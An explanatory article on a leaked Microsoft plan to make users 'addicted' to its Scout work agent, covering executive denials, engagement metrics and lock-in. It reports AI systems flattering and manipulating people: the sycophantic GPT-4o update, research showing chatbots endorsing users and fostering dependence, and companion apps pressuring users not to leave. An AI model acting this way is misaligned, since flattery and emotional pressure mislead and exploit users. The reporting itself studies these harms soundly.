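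The instructions under the heading support this reading. Shahine and Werner proposed to hook people with skills and tools, and their examples of what the app would do were chores, such as sorting the inbox, that people don't crave.

The strongest evidence may be the sentence "This is already happening organically." The users were Shahine and Werner's own colleagues, including, according to the document, the chief executive. Shahine and Werner presented this as good news, which they would hardly have done in a document with their names at the top if they had meant that they were giving a thousand Microsoft employees a behavioural disorder. They must have expected readers inside the company to welcome it.

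All this makes it very unlikely that they meant addiction in the clinical sense. It is weaker evidence that the plan as a whole was harmless, because the word was still slang for something, judging by the sentence beneath the heading: a product that office workers would find hard to give up. A company can achieve that by making the product very good, or by making it difficult to switch to another.

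## What Microsoft and Nadella denied

Before publishing, 404 Media told Microsoft that its article would be about the phrase "make people addicted" and asked for comment and context. According to 404 Media, Microsoft replied with a link to the public announcement of Scout and answered none of the questions. The article appeared on Tuesday 2 June without an explanation from Microsoft.

Two days later, on Thursday 4 June, the subscription technology business site The Information reported an internal message from Nadella to Microsoft staff. Nadella called addiction "absolutely a non goal" and wrote that Microsoft was, if anything, doing "the exact opposite". He said Microsoft wanted AI to empower people and add "real value to human endeavor", and that its teams should be clear about this. He said he was unsure what the document was or who was "writing and leaking this nonsense", and suggested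 that those responsible "may want to go work elsewhere".

The Information also quoted a statement from Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, who said Scout was for "helping people accomplish tasks more effectively—not encouraging dependency" and added, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." Early on Friday, Simons added a slightly longer version to his Android Authority story, which included a sentence about "human-centered AI" and Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. Both versions end by promising people "clear choice and control in how they engage", and neither mentions the document or uses the word "addicted".

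404 Media replied that its original article had named the people who wrote the document, and that one of them, Omar Shahine, had the job title "Corporate Vice President of Microsoft Scout" and had written the launch post. It also complained that Microsoft had ignored its questions and then attacked its report. The claim that Microsoft attacked the report is a little overstated. Nadella applied the word "nonsense" to something people were "writing and leaking", which must be the document, and Shaw didn't mention 404 Media's article.

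Neither man said that the document was fake or that 404 Media had misquoted it. Nadella's suggestion that the people responsible might work elsewhere makes sense only if he thought they were Microsoft employees. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to “make people addicted” to AI* (2026) presented both sides and concluded that it was impossible to tell what was true. That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the two sides disagree about what Microsoft wants, but nobody has disputed the quotations.

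### Who received the message

404 Media and Kotaku write that Nadella sent his message to "staff", while The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he wrote to about 50 top engineers. The two accounts are compatible, and both are based on The Information's report. Nadella most likely addressed a small senior group rather than the whole company. His request to make sure that "our teams are clear" also suggests that he was writing to people who run teams.

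An earlier Decoder article, also based on The Information's reporting, described Nadella as highly active in an internal Teams channel with about 100 top engineers, where he posted detailed criticism of AI products that fell short. Nobody has reported whether he used that channel this time.

Nadella addressed the message to a private audience, but it became the "very public point" that Battelle (2026) called it in *Should AI Be Addictive?*. Kotaku suspected that the message's appearance in the press was convenient for Microsoft, which is possible. Shaw's statement shows that the company knew about The Information's story before it ran and wanted to be quoted in it, but that isn't evidence that the company arranged the leak.

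### "Absolutely a non goal"

In software planning, a non-goal is something a team deliberately leaves out of a project, and plans often list non-goals so that nobody wastes time on them. Nadella was therefore telling his engineers to rule out addiction, which goes further than saying it had never come up.

There is no particular reason to doubt that Nadella's message expressed his own view. But it conflicts with what Scout's team had planned in the spring, judging by the name of phase one. He and the team may have wanted different things.

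"The exact opposite" is harder to make sense of. Kotaku asked if this meant Microsoft was building an AI it hoped everyone would hate and never use again. Nadella seems to have meant that Microsoft wants to empower people, and that this is the opposite of addicting them. That makes sense if addiction means losing control, but empowering people often makes them dependent. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do far more than one with a ledger, but may be unable to do much when the spreadsheet won't open.

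### What Nadella knew

404 Media found it absurd that Nadella could be unsure who had written the document. It concluded that he either couldn't read or didn't know what was going on with some of his company's best-known products. Kotaku thought he was pretending to be unsure.

A more innocent explanation is that Nadella didn't know the head of Scout wrote the document. He linked to Futurism's article, which Landymore opens with a joke that "some copywriter at Microsoft" is getting a stern talking-to. Landymore names neither Shahine nor Werner where he describes the document. 404 Media's article does name them, but below the point where readers have to sign up. Someone who had read only the Futurism article, and quickly, could have missed who wrote the document.

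This doesn't excuse Microsoft as a whole. Its press office knew about the "addicted" language before publication, and Nadella could have asked Shahine about it before writing to 50 engineers. The document listed Nadella as a ClawPilot user, but that doesn't prove he had seen it, because people rarely read the planning documents for the apps they use.

Nadella assured his engineers that Microsoft was doing the opposite of a plan he said he didn't recognise. He may have known the product well enough to be right, but if he hadn't seen the document, his denial is weaker evidence of the document's purpose.

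### Screen time and dependency

Shaw's claim about screen time is probably true, but it doesn't address the plan to make people addicted. Suppose a finance clerk spends six hours a month on expense claims and late invoices. Scout takes over both tasks and she spends only 20 minutes a month approving its drafts, so she gains more than five hours, as Microsoft promised. Within a few months, her manager has filled those hours with other work. If Scout then stops working, she no longer has the six hours a month she needs to do those tasks herself.

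Her screen time has fallen and her dependence has grown because the agent saves her time. The more time an agent saves, the more its user loses when it goes away. MediaPost made a similar point about advertising in June, noting that advertisers have traditionally chased clicks and screen time, but that "addiction" to an agent that works in the background might be a more useful measure.

Shaw's denial that Microsoft wants more screen time addresses the usual complaint about social media better than the complaint about Scout. Battelle sees talk of addiction as a stand-in for criticism of the advertising business, in which companies earn more when people keep looking. He adds that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies. Shaw therefore gave up very little with this denial, and an always-on agent would be a strange way to increase screen time anyway.

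Kotaku dismissed the whole statement as close to meaningless. That is unfair, because Shaw also said that Scout was not about "encouraging dependency", which contradicts the plan's aim of daily dependence. Simons also found the statement hard to reconcile with the document, even granting that Scout is meant to reduce screen time.

There are two ways to reconcile them. Shaw may have used "dependency" for something unhealthy, while Shahine and Werner meant only that people would come to trust the app and use it every day. Or the team's aims may have changed between the spring and the launch. Microsoft has offered neither explanation. The longer version of the statement also describes helping people with tasks as the product's "focus", a small qualification that leaves room for the company to welcome other results.

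The internal document is better evidence of what the team wanted in the spring than Shaw's statement is. Microsoft employees wrote it about their own product and had no obvious reason to make their aims sound worse than they were. Shaw was writing for the press while the leak was embarrassing the company. But he may have known about later intentions that the document couldn't show, and the aims recorded in April don't establish how the product affects people in December.

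### Choice and control

Microsoft's promise of "choice and control" has the most support in the record. Scout launched with approval prompts switched on, and users could stop a job midway.

These controls govern what the agent does, but they have little to do with whether its user could manage without it. A user could direct every step the agent takes and still have no other way to get the work done.

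Choice is also more complicated at work than with a phone app, because the employer first decides whether to adopt Scout. An employee can presumably leave the app closed, but she may find it harder to avoid keeping up with colleagues who use it. That would be true of any tool that saves time, and nobody has yet reported how much pressure Scout's users feel.

### Did Microsoft intend to make people addicted?

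404 Media's headline says that "Microsoft" wants to make people addicted. The text below it is more careful: addicting users is the explicit goal of "the people developing the product", 404 Media writes. To get from those people to the company takes an argument, roughly this one:

1. The leaders of the Scout project wrote the document.
2. They made "Make people addicted" the first phase of their plan.
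3. They had the authority to pursue that plan.
4. If people with authority over a product write a plan for it, their aim is the company's aim for that product.
5. So Microsoft aimed to make people addicted to Scout.

The information about who wrote the plan comes from 404 Media's reporting, which Microsoft has not disputed. Shahine ran the project, so his authority is fairly clear, though he presumably needed approval from his superiors to release the app to customers. No outlet has reported who, if anyone, approved the plan itself.

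The hard step is inferring the company's aim from the team's. A company's aims come from the people who make its decisions, most of whom are not the chief executive. If a restaurant's head chef plans a new autumn menu, it is fair to say that the restaurant plans to serve it, even if the owner hasn't heard about it. If the owner then forbids it, the restaurant no longer plans to serve it, although it did before. On this view, the document is decent evidence that Microsoft, through the people it had put in charge, had the aim in the spring. It is much weaker evidence that senior management shared the aim, or that anyone still had it after 4 June.

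Parts of the document described work already under way, though it may have been only a draft, and nobody has reported that it was final. The team was to "continue" shipping the standalone app, and the growth it wanted was "already happening". Microsoft then released a standalone desktop app to which users could add skills, as phase one proposed. Almost any plan for Scout would have included those steps, so the release doesn't prove that the team was following the document, but it makes the plan hard to dismiss as an abandoned idea.

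Another objection is that "addicted" was loose talk. Nadella gave this some support about a week after his denial, when he used a similar word about his own AI use. *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"* (Okemwa, 2026) reported on 13 June that he had described himself as a "tokenmaxxer", someone who uses the most powerful AI models for everything. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually pay by the token.) "So it is addictive," Nadella said, in the version quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*.

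Nadella was obviously not reporting a medical condition, and if he can use the word that way in an interview, a vice president can use it in a planning document without meaning anything clinical. But he was also warning that the benefit of using a model has to justify its cost, and admitting that he overused the models anyway. That is closer to describing a self-control problem than to praising a good product. The remark supports the view that people at Microsoft use the word casually, but it is less reassuring about whether the behavior it describes is harmless.

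The objection that Nadella disowned the plan is the most serious of the three. He can overrule Shahine, and he told senior engineers that Microsoft did not want addiction. That counts strongly against any claim that the company as a whole adopted the aim. But the team had already written the plan, and he sent his message only after the document had become a news story. He also didn't mention the skills and tools that were meant to produce daily dependence, so a manager on the team could have deleted the heading, kept every instruction under it, and believed that she had done as he asked.

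Kotaku argued that the document was hardly needed to establish intent, because AI companies have spent so much that they must either hook customers and raise prices or sell customers' data. That argument is about motive, and it applies equally to Microsoft's competitors. The document shows more than motive, because in it two named people wrote down what they meant to do.

### "They may want to go work elsewhere"

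Nadella's remark about working elsewhere could have been aimed at the people who wrote the document or those who leaked it. His wording covers both, because he referred to whoever was "writing and leaking" the nonsense as if they were the same people, though they almost certainly weren't.

Most of the coverage took Nadella to be rebuking the authors. Battelle described him as chastising his own team "for saying the quiet part out loud", and The Decoder described him in its headline as torching a vice president's plan. The Information seems to have read the message the same way, since its story's URL refers to a rebuke of an executive's plan. The rest of the message fits this reading, because it is about which goals Microsoft's teams should have. If this reading is right, Nadella had, possibly without realising it, told the head of a product launched two days earlier that he might want to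 leave.

The other reading is less flattering to Nadella. Someone at Microsoft was worried enough by the document to show it to journalists, and two employees discussed it with 404 Media. His hint about working elsewhere would have sounded like a threat to them, and Kotaku did refer to "veiled threats". A company that wanted to catch this sort of language early would want employees to object to it, and his message, which was also leaked, could easily have discouraged them. Since Nadella said he didn't know who was responsible, he may simply have been angry at everyone involved. He has not clarified the remark in public.

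### What happened afterwards

The headline on TokenFeed, a small news site, said that Nadella "kills" the plan, which overstates his message. He called addiction a non-goal and asked for clarity, but he did not cancel any phase of the plan or order any change to Scout, and he said he wasn't sure what the document was. TokenFeed also quoted him as saying "absolutely not a goal". The Decoder had used those words, but Nadella's were "absolutely a non goal".

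Shahine kept his job at least through the summer. In August, his website and his biography on Microsoft's site, *Omar Shahine posts*, both still said that he led the team behind Scout. This makes it unlikely that Nadella wanted the authors gone once he knew who they were, although he could have reprimanded them privately. Shahine's list of press coverage included long interviews with him and Werner about the product but nothing about the leak, as one would expect from a list he compiled himself. Neither man appears to have explained the phrase in public.

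Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years*, reported Shaw's departure in September. Shaw had worked with all three of Microsoft's chief executives, and nothing in the report connects his exit to Scout.

Microsoft has not announced any revision of the plan. It dropped the name Scout in September, but it had been using "Autopilots" for the product's category since the launch, so the change was not necessarily an attempt to escape the bad publicity. In August Fortune (2026) described an agent function "internally named Autopilot" as part of a combined Copilot app, a project it had first reported in May. The move into Copilot therefore seems to have been planned before the leak. The move also broadly follows the document's path from a standalone app to a platform, though Microsoft might well have done the same without the document.

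The clearest instruction to use less AI came from executive vice president Jay Parikh, who was concerned about cost. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026), he told employees by email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". Microsoft switched its internal default to a cheaper model and, from July, capped each division's spending on tokens. Many engineers had been using hundreds of dollars' worth a month, and some a few thousand. The caps applied to Microsoft's own staff and did not limit how much work customers could give Scout.

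## Usage as a measure of success

Shahine cited heavy use as evidence that the ClawPilot pilot was going well. He pointed to daily usage, retention and "intensity of usage (chats, queries, workflows, skills)", as quoted by IBTimes UK. Software companies call these engagement measures, and most track some version of them. The numbers would rise if phase one of the plan worked, but they would also rise for reasons that don't benefit the user.

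### What the measures count

The published part of the document doesn't define its terms, but they have usual meanings. Daily usage is the number of people who use a product on a given day, often expressed as a share of everyone who has it. Retention is the share of a fixed starting group who still use the product after a set period, such as four weeks. Intensity is how much each active person does. A chat is a conversation with the agent, a query is one request within it, and a workflow is a task with several steps.

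Suppose five people in an accounts department install the agent on the same Monday and use it as follows in the fifth week.

| Employee | Days opened | Chats | Queries | Workflow runs | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 5 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Payroll clerk | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Auditor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Manager | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

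Adding up the days each person opened the agent gives 12 over five working days, an average of 2.4 users a day, or 48% of the group. Three of the five people opened it at least once, which makes four-week retention 60%. Those three averaged 5.7 chats, 18 queries, 5 workflow runs and 1.7 skills each.

In her first week, the credit controller set up a job that sorts invoices four times a day, and she hasn't opened the app since. If a background job counts as activity, retention is 80% and daily usage rises to 68%. She may be the agent's most satisfied user, or she may have forgotten that the job exists. This question hardly arises with a word processor, because it does nothing while it is closed.

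Averages can also mislead because measured intensity can rise when the agent loses a user. If the auditor stops using the agent next week and everyone else carries on as before, chats per active user rise from 5.7 to 7.5 and queries from 18 to 25.

### Forty jobs and two hours of corrections

*Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Scout "remains active in the background". Its users can therefore get very different things from it on the same day. For example, a purchasing manager might schedule 40 jobs that chase deliveries and file receipts, then glance at the results once. A budget analyst might ask the agent for a spreadsheet, find that the totals are wrong, and spend two hours in the chat window getting it to fix them.

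| Measure | Purchasing manager | Budget analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Active that day | Yes | Yes |
| Counts towards retention | Yes | Yes |
| Chats | 0 | 1 |
| Queries | 0 | 60 |
| Workflow runs | 40 | 1 |
| Skills used | 4 | 1 |
| Time in the app | 1 minute | 120 minutes |

Daily usage and retention do not distinguish the manager from the analyst. The manager scores higher on workflows and skills, and the analyst scores higher on every measure that involves typing. A product team that tracked only queries would want more users like the analyst, even though he is probably frustrated.

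The number of workflow runs doesn't show whether the agent helped. If each of the manager's jobs saves her three minutes, she has gained about two hours, but if the jobs produce summaries that nobody reads, she has gained nothing. If the analyst could have built the spreadsheet by hand in an hour, he lost an hour by using the agent, but if it would have taken him an eight-hour day, he saved six hours despite the mistakes. Measuring the benefit requires knowing what would have happened without the agent, which a usage log doesn't record.

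It is reasonable to treat usage as evidence that a tool is useful. Office workers are busy, and according to the planning document nobody pushed Microsoft's staff to adopt ClawPilot, so people who kept opening it for months presumably got some benefit from it. But continued use is weaker evidence than abandonment, which probably means that a tool people were free to keep wasn't worth the trouble. People who keep using a tool may find it useful, but they may also have trouble leaving it alone, find it hard to switch, or have a boss who expects them to use it.

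### How a usage target changes a product

A usage figure in a report does little harm. The trouble starts when a team has to make it go up.

Teams often choose features with an A/B test, in which they randomly split users between two versions and keep the one that scores better. Suppose the target is daily users, and the team is deciding how to deliver a morning brief. Version A puts the text in an email, while version B sends a link that opens the app. The brief is the same, and B wastes a few seconds of each reader's morning. B still wins, even if nobody on the team wants to waste people's time, because everyone who opens the app to read the brief counts as an active user.

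An agent could notify users only when it needs a decision, or it could announce every finished job. Each announcement brings a few people back, so a team with a usage target has a reason to send more until users start to mute them. Scout's approval prompts are a safety feature, but they also bring users back to the app. Regardless of whether a step is safe, a team with a target for daily users would have a reason to keep asking for approval, while a team with a target for workflow runs would have a reason to steer people towards "Always allow". Nobody has reported that Microsoft tuned Scout's prompts this way.

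Training on user approval has a deeper effect because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores, known as reward signals, can come from many sources, including users who click a thumbs-up button. A click records what someone liked at that moment. If people tend to like agreement, agreeable responses score higher and the model drifts towards flattery without anyone intending it. People also tend to go back to what they like, so approval and usage are related, though not the same.

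### The GPT-4o update

This seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

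In its fuller account, OpenAI describes several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the shift worse. It called this an early assessment, so the clicks' role has not been proven.

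OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and a week later it described this decision as "the wrong call".

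The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between responses, and usage patterns. The company had also trained the model partly on such clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

Neither post describes a usage target or suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people. That makes the episode more relevant to Scout, where the worry is less about bad intent than about a team trusting its metrics. Scout's menu in June included OpenAI's models, so a fault in their training could have reached Microsoft's customers too. For example, a purchasing manager might be told that her supplier contract was excellent when it wasn't. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

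### Flattery and the wish to return

The best evidence that flattery brings people back comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that they did. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

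Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. According to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

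After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its responses were better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. A company choosing between the two models by expected retention would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

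The 13% is a difference in what people said they would do, minutes after one conversation. Cheng and colleagues did not follow them to see who came back. The study also had no neutral version. It compared the flattering model with one that told people they had behaved unacceptably, so some of the gap may come from people's dislike of being criticized. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

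These chatbots gave advice about personal conflicts. The result might well apply when an office worker asks Scout whether her angry email to a colleague is fair. It is much less relevant to filing expenses, where there is little to flatter and the finance department will reject a bad claim regardless of what the agent said about it.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when someone says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a scripted farewell.

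On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for instance with a complaint that it was too early to leave or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, did this, so such pressure is evidently avoidable. It is harder to say whether the other companies wanted it, since Character.ai, for one, advertises millions of characters that its users created.

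In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, and the researchers randomly varied the chatbot's reply. When it simply said goodbye back, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other kinds of pressure, including guilt and a pretend grab at the user's arm, also made people stay longer and send more messages and words.

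De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained some of the increase, but enjoyment explained none of it. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One told the chatbot, "you're going to stop existing lol", which a dashboard counts as another message.

In the last experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A clingy reply could therefore increase time in the app today but lower retention next month, and a team that measured only time in the app would mistake this for an improvement.

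It would be a mistake to apply the 37.4% figure to Scout. People say goodbye to a companion because they treat it as a person, but a payroll clerk using a work agent closes her laptop without saying goodbye. The agent could still write, "Before you go, a supplier is waiting for your answer." This message has the same form as the companion's hook, but she may need to know it. It would be manipulative if the agent had withheld the news until she tried to leave, or if the supplier could easily wait until morning.

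### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Longer studies are rarer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from one minute to almost 28.

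People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their starting levels. They also scored higher on problematic use and on emotional dependence, meaning they felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed when apart from it. Both are closer to craving than to the practical reliance of a clerk who can't do her invoices without Scout.

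The researchers assigned participants a kind of chatbot but not an amount of time to use it, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use is bad for people. A bad month could have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed loneliness overall.

The randomised part of the trial suggests that usage is an unreliable sign even of harm. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for the text group. But at equal usage they scored lower on emotional dependence than the text group, although the difference was smaller among the heaviest users.

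The people in the impersonal group, who discussed subjects such as how history shaped technology, were the most like office users. Their emotional dependence rose more steeply with time than that of people who could talk about anything, so sticking to practical subjects may not protect heavy users. But a daily chat about history is very different from handing over one's inbox, and even more different from using an agent that works while nobody is talking to it.

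*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (November 2026) examines office work, though it concerns AI tools in general and not always-on agents. The study asked 248 knowledge workers to judge short descriptions of situations at work, most of which involved AI. Its main finding is that using language models for work tasks makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. The participants all used AI at work at least a few times a week, the researchers had screened out people who distrusted it, and answers about imagined situations may not match what people do. If the effect is real, it would raise engagement figures and look like success, because employees would be asking AI questions they used to ask colleagues. The change may also benefit colleagues who were tired of answering those questions.

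### Dependence as an advertising measure

MediaPost suggested that "addiction" to an agent could become an advertising metric. This depends on people finding and buying products through the agent. If they do, brands would want to know how attached they are to it. Someone who lets an agent reorder printer paper every month will keep buying whichever brand it picks.

MediaPost didn't explain how anyone would calculate this. One way would be to track the share of purchases a user leaves to the agent and how often she overrules its choices. That would measure reliance, or dependence if she could no longer easily compare suppliers herself, but not addiction.

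The idea is speculation in Scout's case, and MediaPost offered no evidence that Microsoft planned to put adverts in the agent. Microsoft does connect engagement with advertising in its consumer products. On a 2025 marketing page for the consumer version of Copilot, a different product from Scout, it told advertisers that personalised experiences make people more engaged, which improves ad performance. It also claimed that adverts aimed at people close to buying had conversion rates (the share of clicks that lead to a sale or similar result) 76% higher than those of traditional search.

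Microsoft has a simpler reason to care about intensity because it charges for Autopilot, Scout's successor, by usage. It would earn money from both the purchasing manager's 40 jobs and the analyst's two hours of corrections. However, the employer sees the bill and presumably won't keep paying for corrections forever.

### Other ways to measure success

Three months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked, and that an agent could now summarise an inbox without its user being in the app. But it also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

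OpenAI had thus dropped time spent as a measure of success but kept retention, which has the same ambiguity for ChatGPT as for Scout. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still treated usage as evidence of usefulness, presenting data on how people use ChatGPT as a sign that AI was "becoming useful to more people in more ways".

Time saved is the obvious alternative to usage as a measure of Scout's success. It is the time a job would have taken without the agent, minus the time spent instructing, checking and correcting it. The measure is weak because someone has to estimate how long the job would have taken. Suppose the agent writes a manager a meeting brief on each of 20 working days, and its maker counts 45 minutes saved per brief, or 15 hours a month. If the manager would have written only four of those briefs herself, the agent has replaced three hours of work. If she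 also spends five minutes reading and checking each of the 20, she saves an hour and 20 minutes.

Counting tasks completed correctly avoids that guess, but office work often has no answer key, and whoever decides what "correctly" means can influence the score. A company can make its agent look better by choosing easy tasks, splitting one job into ten, or letting the agent report its own success. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated office work, avoids relying on self-reports by grading what the agent actually did. People also took the test, with the same inbox, deadlines and simulated coworkers, to provide a human standard for comparison. Some of them disputed the checks used to grade them, and the researchers had to audit those checks.

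The remaining option is to ask users later, once they know whether the budget added up. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could game this measure by surveying only current users, which leaves out dissatisfied people who quit, or by asking just after a success. Even honest answers would miss errors that users never found. Many participants in the sycophancy experiments described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and they might have said the same three months later.

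A randomised comparison would be harder to manipulate than a usage log. An employer could give the agent to half a department, make the other half wait, and compare their finished work, errors and overtime after six months. This would be slow and would annoy those who had to wait, but unlike the log, it would show how employees do the same work without the agent.

At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, and said that this raised the question of whether it was "worth it". The number of registered agents doesn't measure their value. In its June statement to Simons about Scout, Microsoft promised "more time back" without saying how much time or how it would measure it. The published parts of the planning document contain claims about usage but no figures for hours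 saved. Microsoft was well placed to measure time savings before the launch, because more than 1,000 of its own employees were already using ClawPilot.

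## How a work agent becomes hard to leave

Shahine and Werner expected a "skill and tool ecosystem" to make people depend on ClawPilot daily. People can depend on having an agent without being stuck with one brand, just as they can depend on a mobile phone but change network and keep their number. Whether Scout's users are stuck depends on their switching cost, which is the time, money and function they would lose by moving to another product. They are locked in if they stay only because that cost exceeds what they would gain from a better product.

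The published text doesn't list the parts of the ecosystem. An established Scout user would probably have some custom skills, saved memories and a few scheduled jobs. Her colleagues would also be used to the agent, and her employer would already be paying for the software around it. Some of these would be much easier to take elsewhere than others.

### Skills, memory and scheduled jobs

Custom skills are the easiest part to move. According to Microsoft's manual for the June version, they are stored as text files in a folder on the user's computer. The manual's sample skill, a weekly status report, has Scout summarise the past week's sent emails, calendar events and completed tasks by project. A user can copy that file, and another agent that follows written instructions could probably use it. But the new agent would need permission to read the mailbox and calendar, and the user would have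 to check that its reports were as good.

Users don't always have to write skills themselves. *Tools Streamline Creation of Reusable Skills, Scheduled Automations for AI Agents* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft tools that record on-screen work and turn it into a skill. This could make leaving easier, because a recorded routine also documents how to do the job. However, the three products Smith lists as able to use the skills (Scout, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio) all belong to Microsoft.

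Memory is harder to move. Scout automatically saves what it identifies as important, so a user may not know how much it has stored. Microsoft's manual covers how to view and delete memories but mentions no way to export them. In its responsible-AI FAQ, Microsoft says it supports portability requests, in which a person asks for a copy of their data to take elsewhere, but it doesn't specify the format. A user could copy a short list of preferences by hand, but it would be harder to replace the searchable record of past sessions, which lets them ask Scout how they handled a similar problem last year.

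Scheduled jobs are somewhere in between. A user can retype the instruction and trigger for each one. Scout can import these definitions from GitHub, but the manual doesn't mention exporting them. She would also have to set up her permissions again, including every "Always allow" she had clicked.

Switching agents is risky because the jobs run unattended. If a clerk switches off Scout on Friday and her new agent isn't ready until Wednesday, nobody sends Monday's reminders about late invoices. If she runs both agents to be safe, some customers get two reminders.

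All this applies to the June desktop app. Autopilot keeps its memory and workspace in the cloud, and it is unclear how much of either a user can export. Scout's early users may be the first to find out how hard moving is, since the app stored their automation instructions on their own computers.

### Colleagues and Microsoft 365

A work agent becomes harder to leave when colleagues get used to it, because an export button could not transfer their habits. Millward reported that Autopilot can watch channels and follow up on threads without a prompt. Colleagues can also address it directly. If six people are used to asking a manager's agent for the latest sales figures, all six would have to adjust if she switched to a better one, but only she would benefit. Economists call it a network effect when a product becomes more valuable to each user because others use it. The June app had little of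 this effect because it ran on one person's computer.

The employer's existing software may be the strongest tie to Scout. An agent for office work needs the company's mail, meetings and documents, which most of Scout's potential customers already keep in Microsoft 365. Spataro says the suite holds more than 19.5 exabytes (19.5 billion gigabytes) of data and gains 90 billion emails a week. He argues that a model needs more than access to this data, and that Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding the relevant parts, produces answers "that traditional APIs can't match" (APIs are interfaces through which outside software can request data).

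Spataro is promoting a product, so he may be exaggerating. If he is right, a rival agent that connected through the ordinary interfaces would give worse answers from the same files. A customer who left could take every document but would lose the system that searched them. The language model is easy to replace, because employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if company policy allows it.

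An employer that wants a rival agent also has to put it through purchasing and a security review, and pay for it while still paying for Microsoft 365. Scout wasn't a free extra either, but a company that already had the required licences could try it without taking on a new supplier.

Being part of Microsoft 365 doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a product. The Miami Herald put Copilot's adoption at about 3% of Microsoft 365 customers at the start of 2026, before Copilot grew to 20 million paid users.

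| Part | What a user loses by leaving | What can come out of the June app |
|---|---|---|
| Custom skills | Time spent testing them with a new agent | The text files |
| Memory | Preferences, past decisions and searchable sessions | Copies made by hand, or data obtained through a portability request |
| Scheduled jobs | Permissions, run history and perhaps a few missed runs | Instructions, if the user retypes them |
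| Colleagues' expectations | Routines that other people have built around the agent | Nothing |
| Place in Microsoft 365 | Work IQ and the convenience of an existing supplier | The company's files, but not Work IQ |

### Cheap first, expensive later

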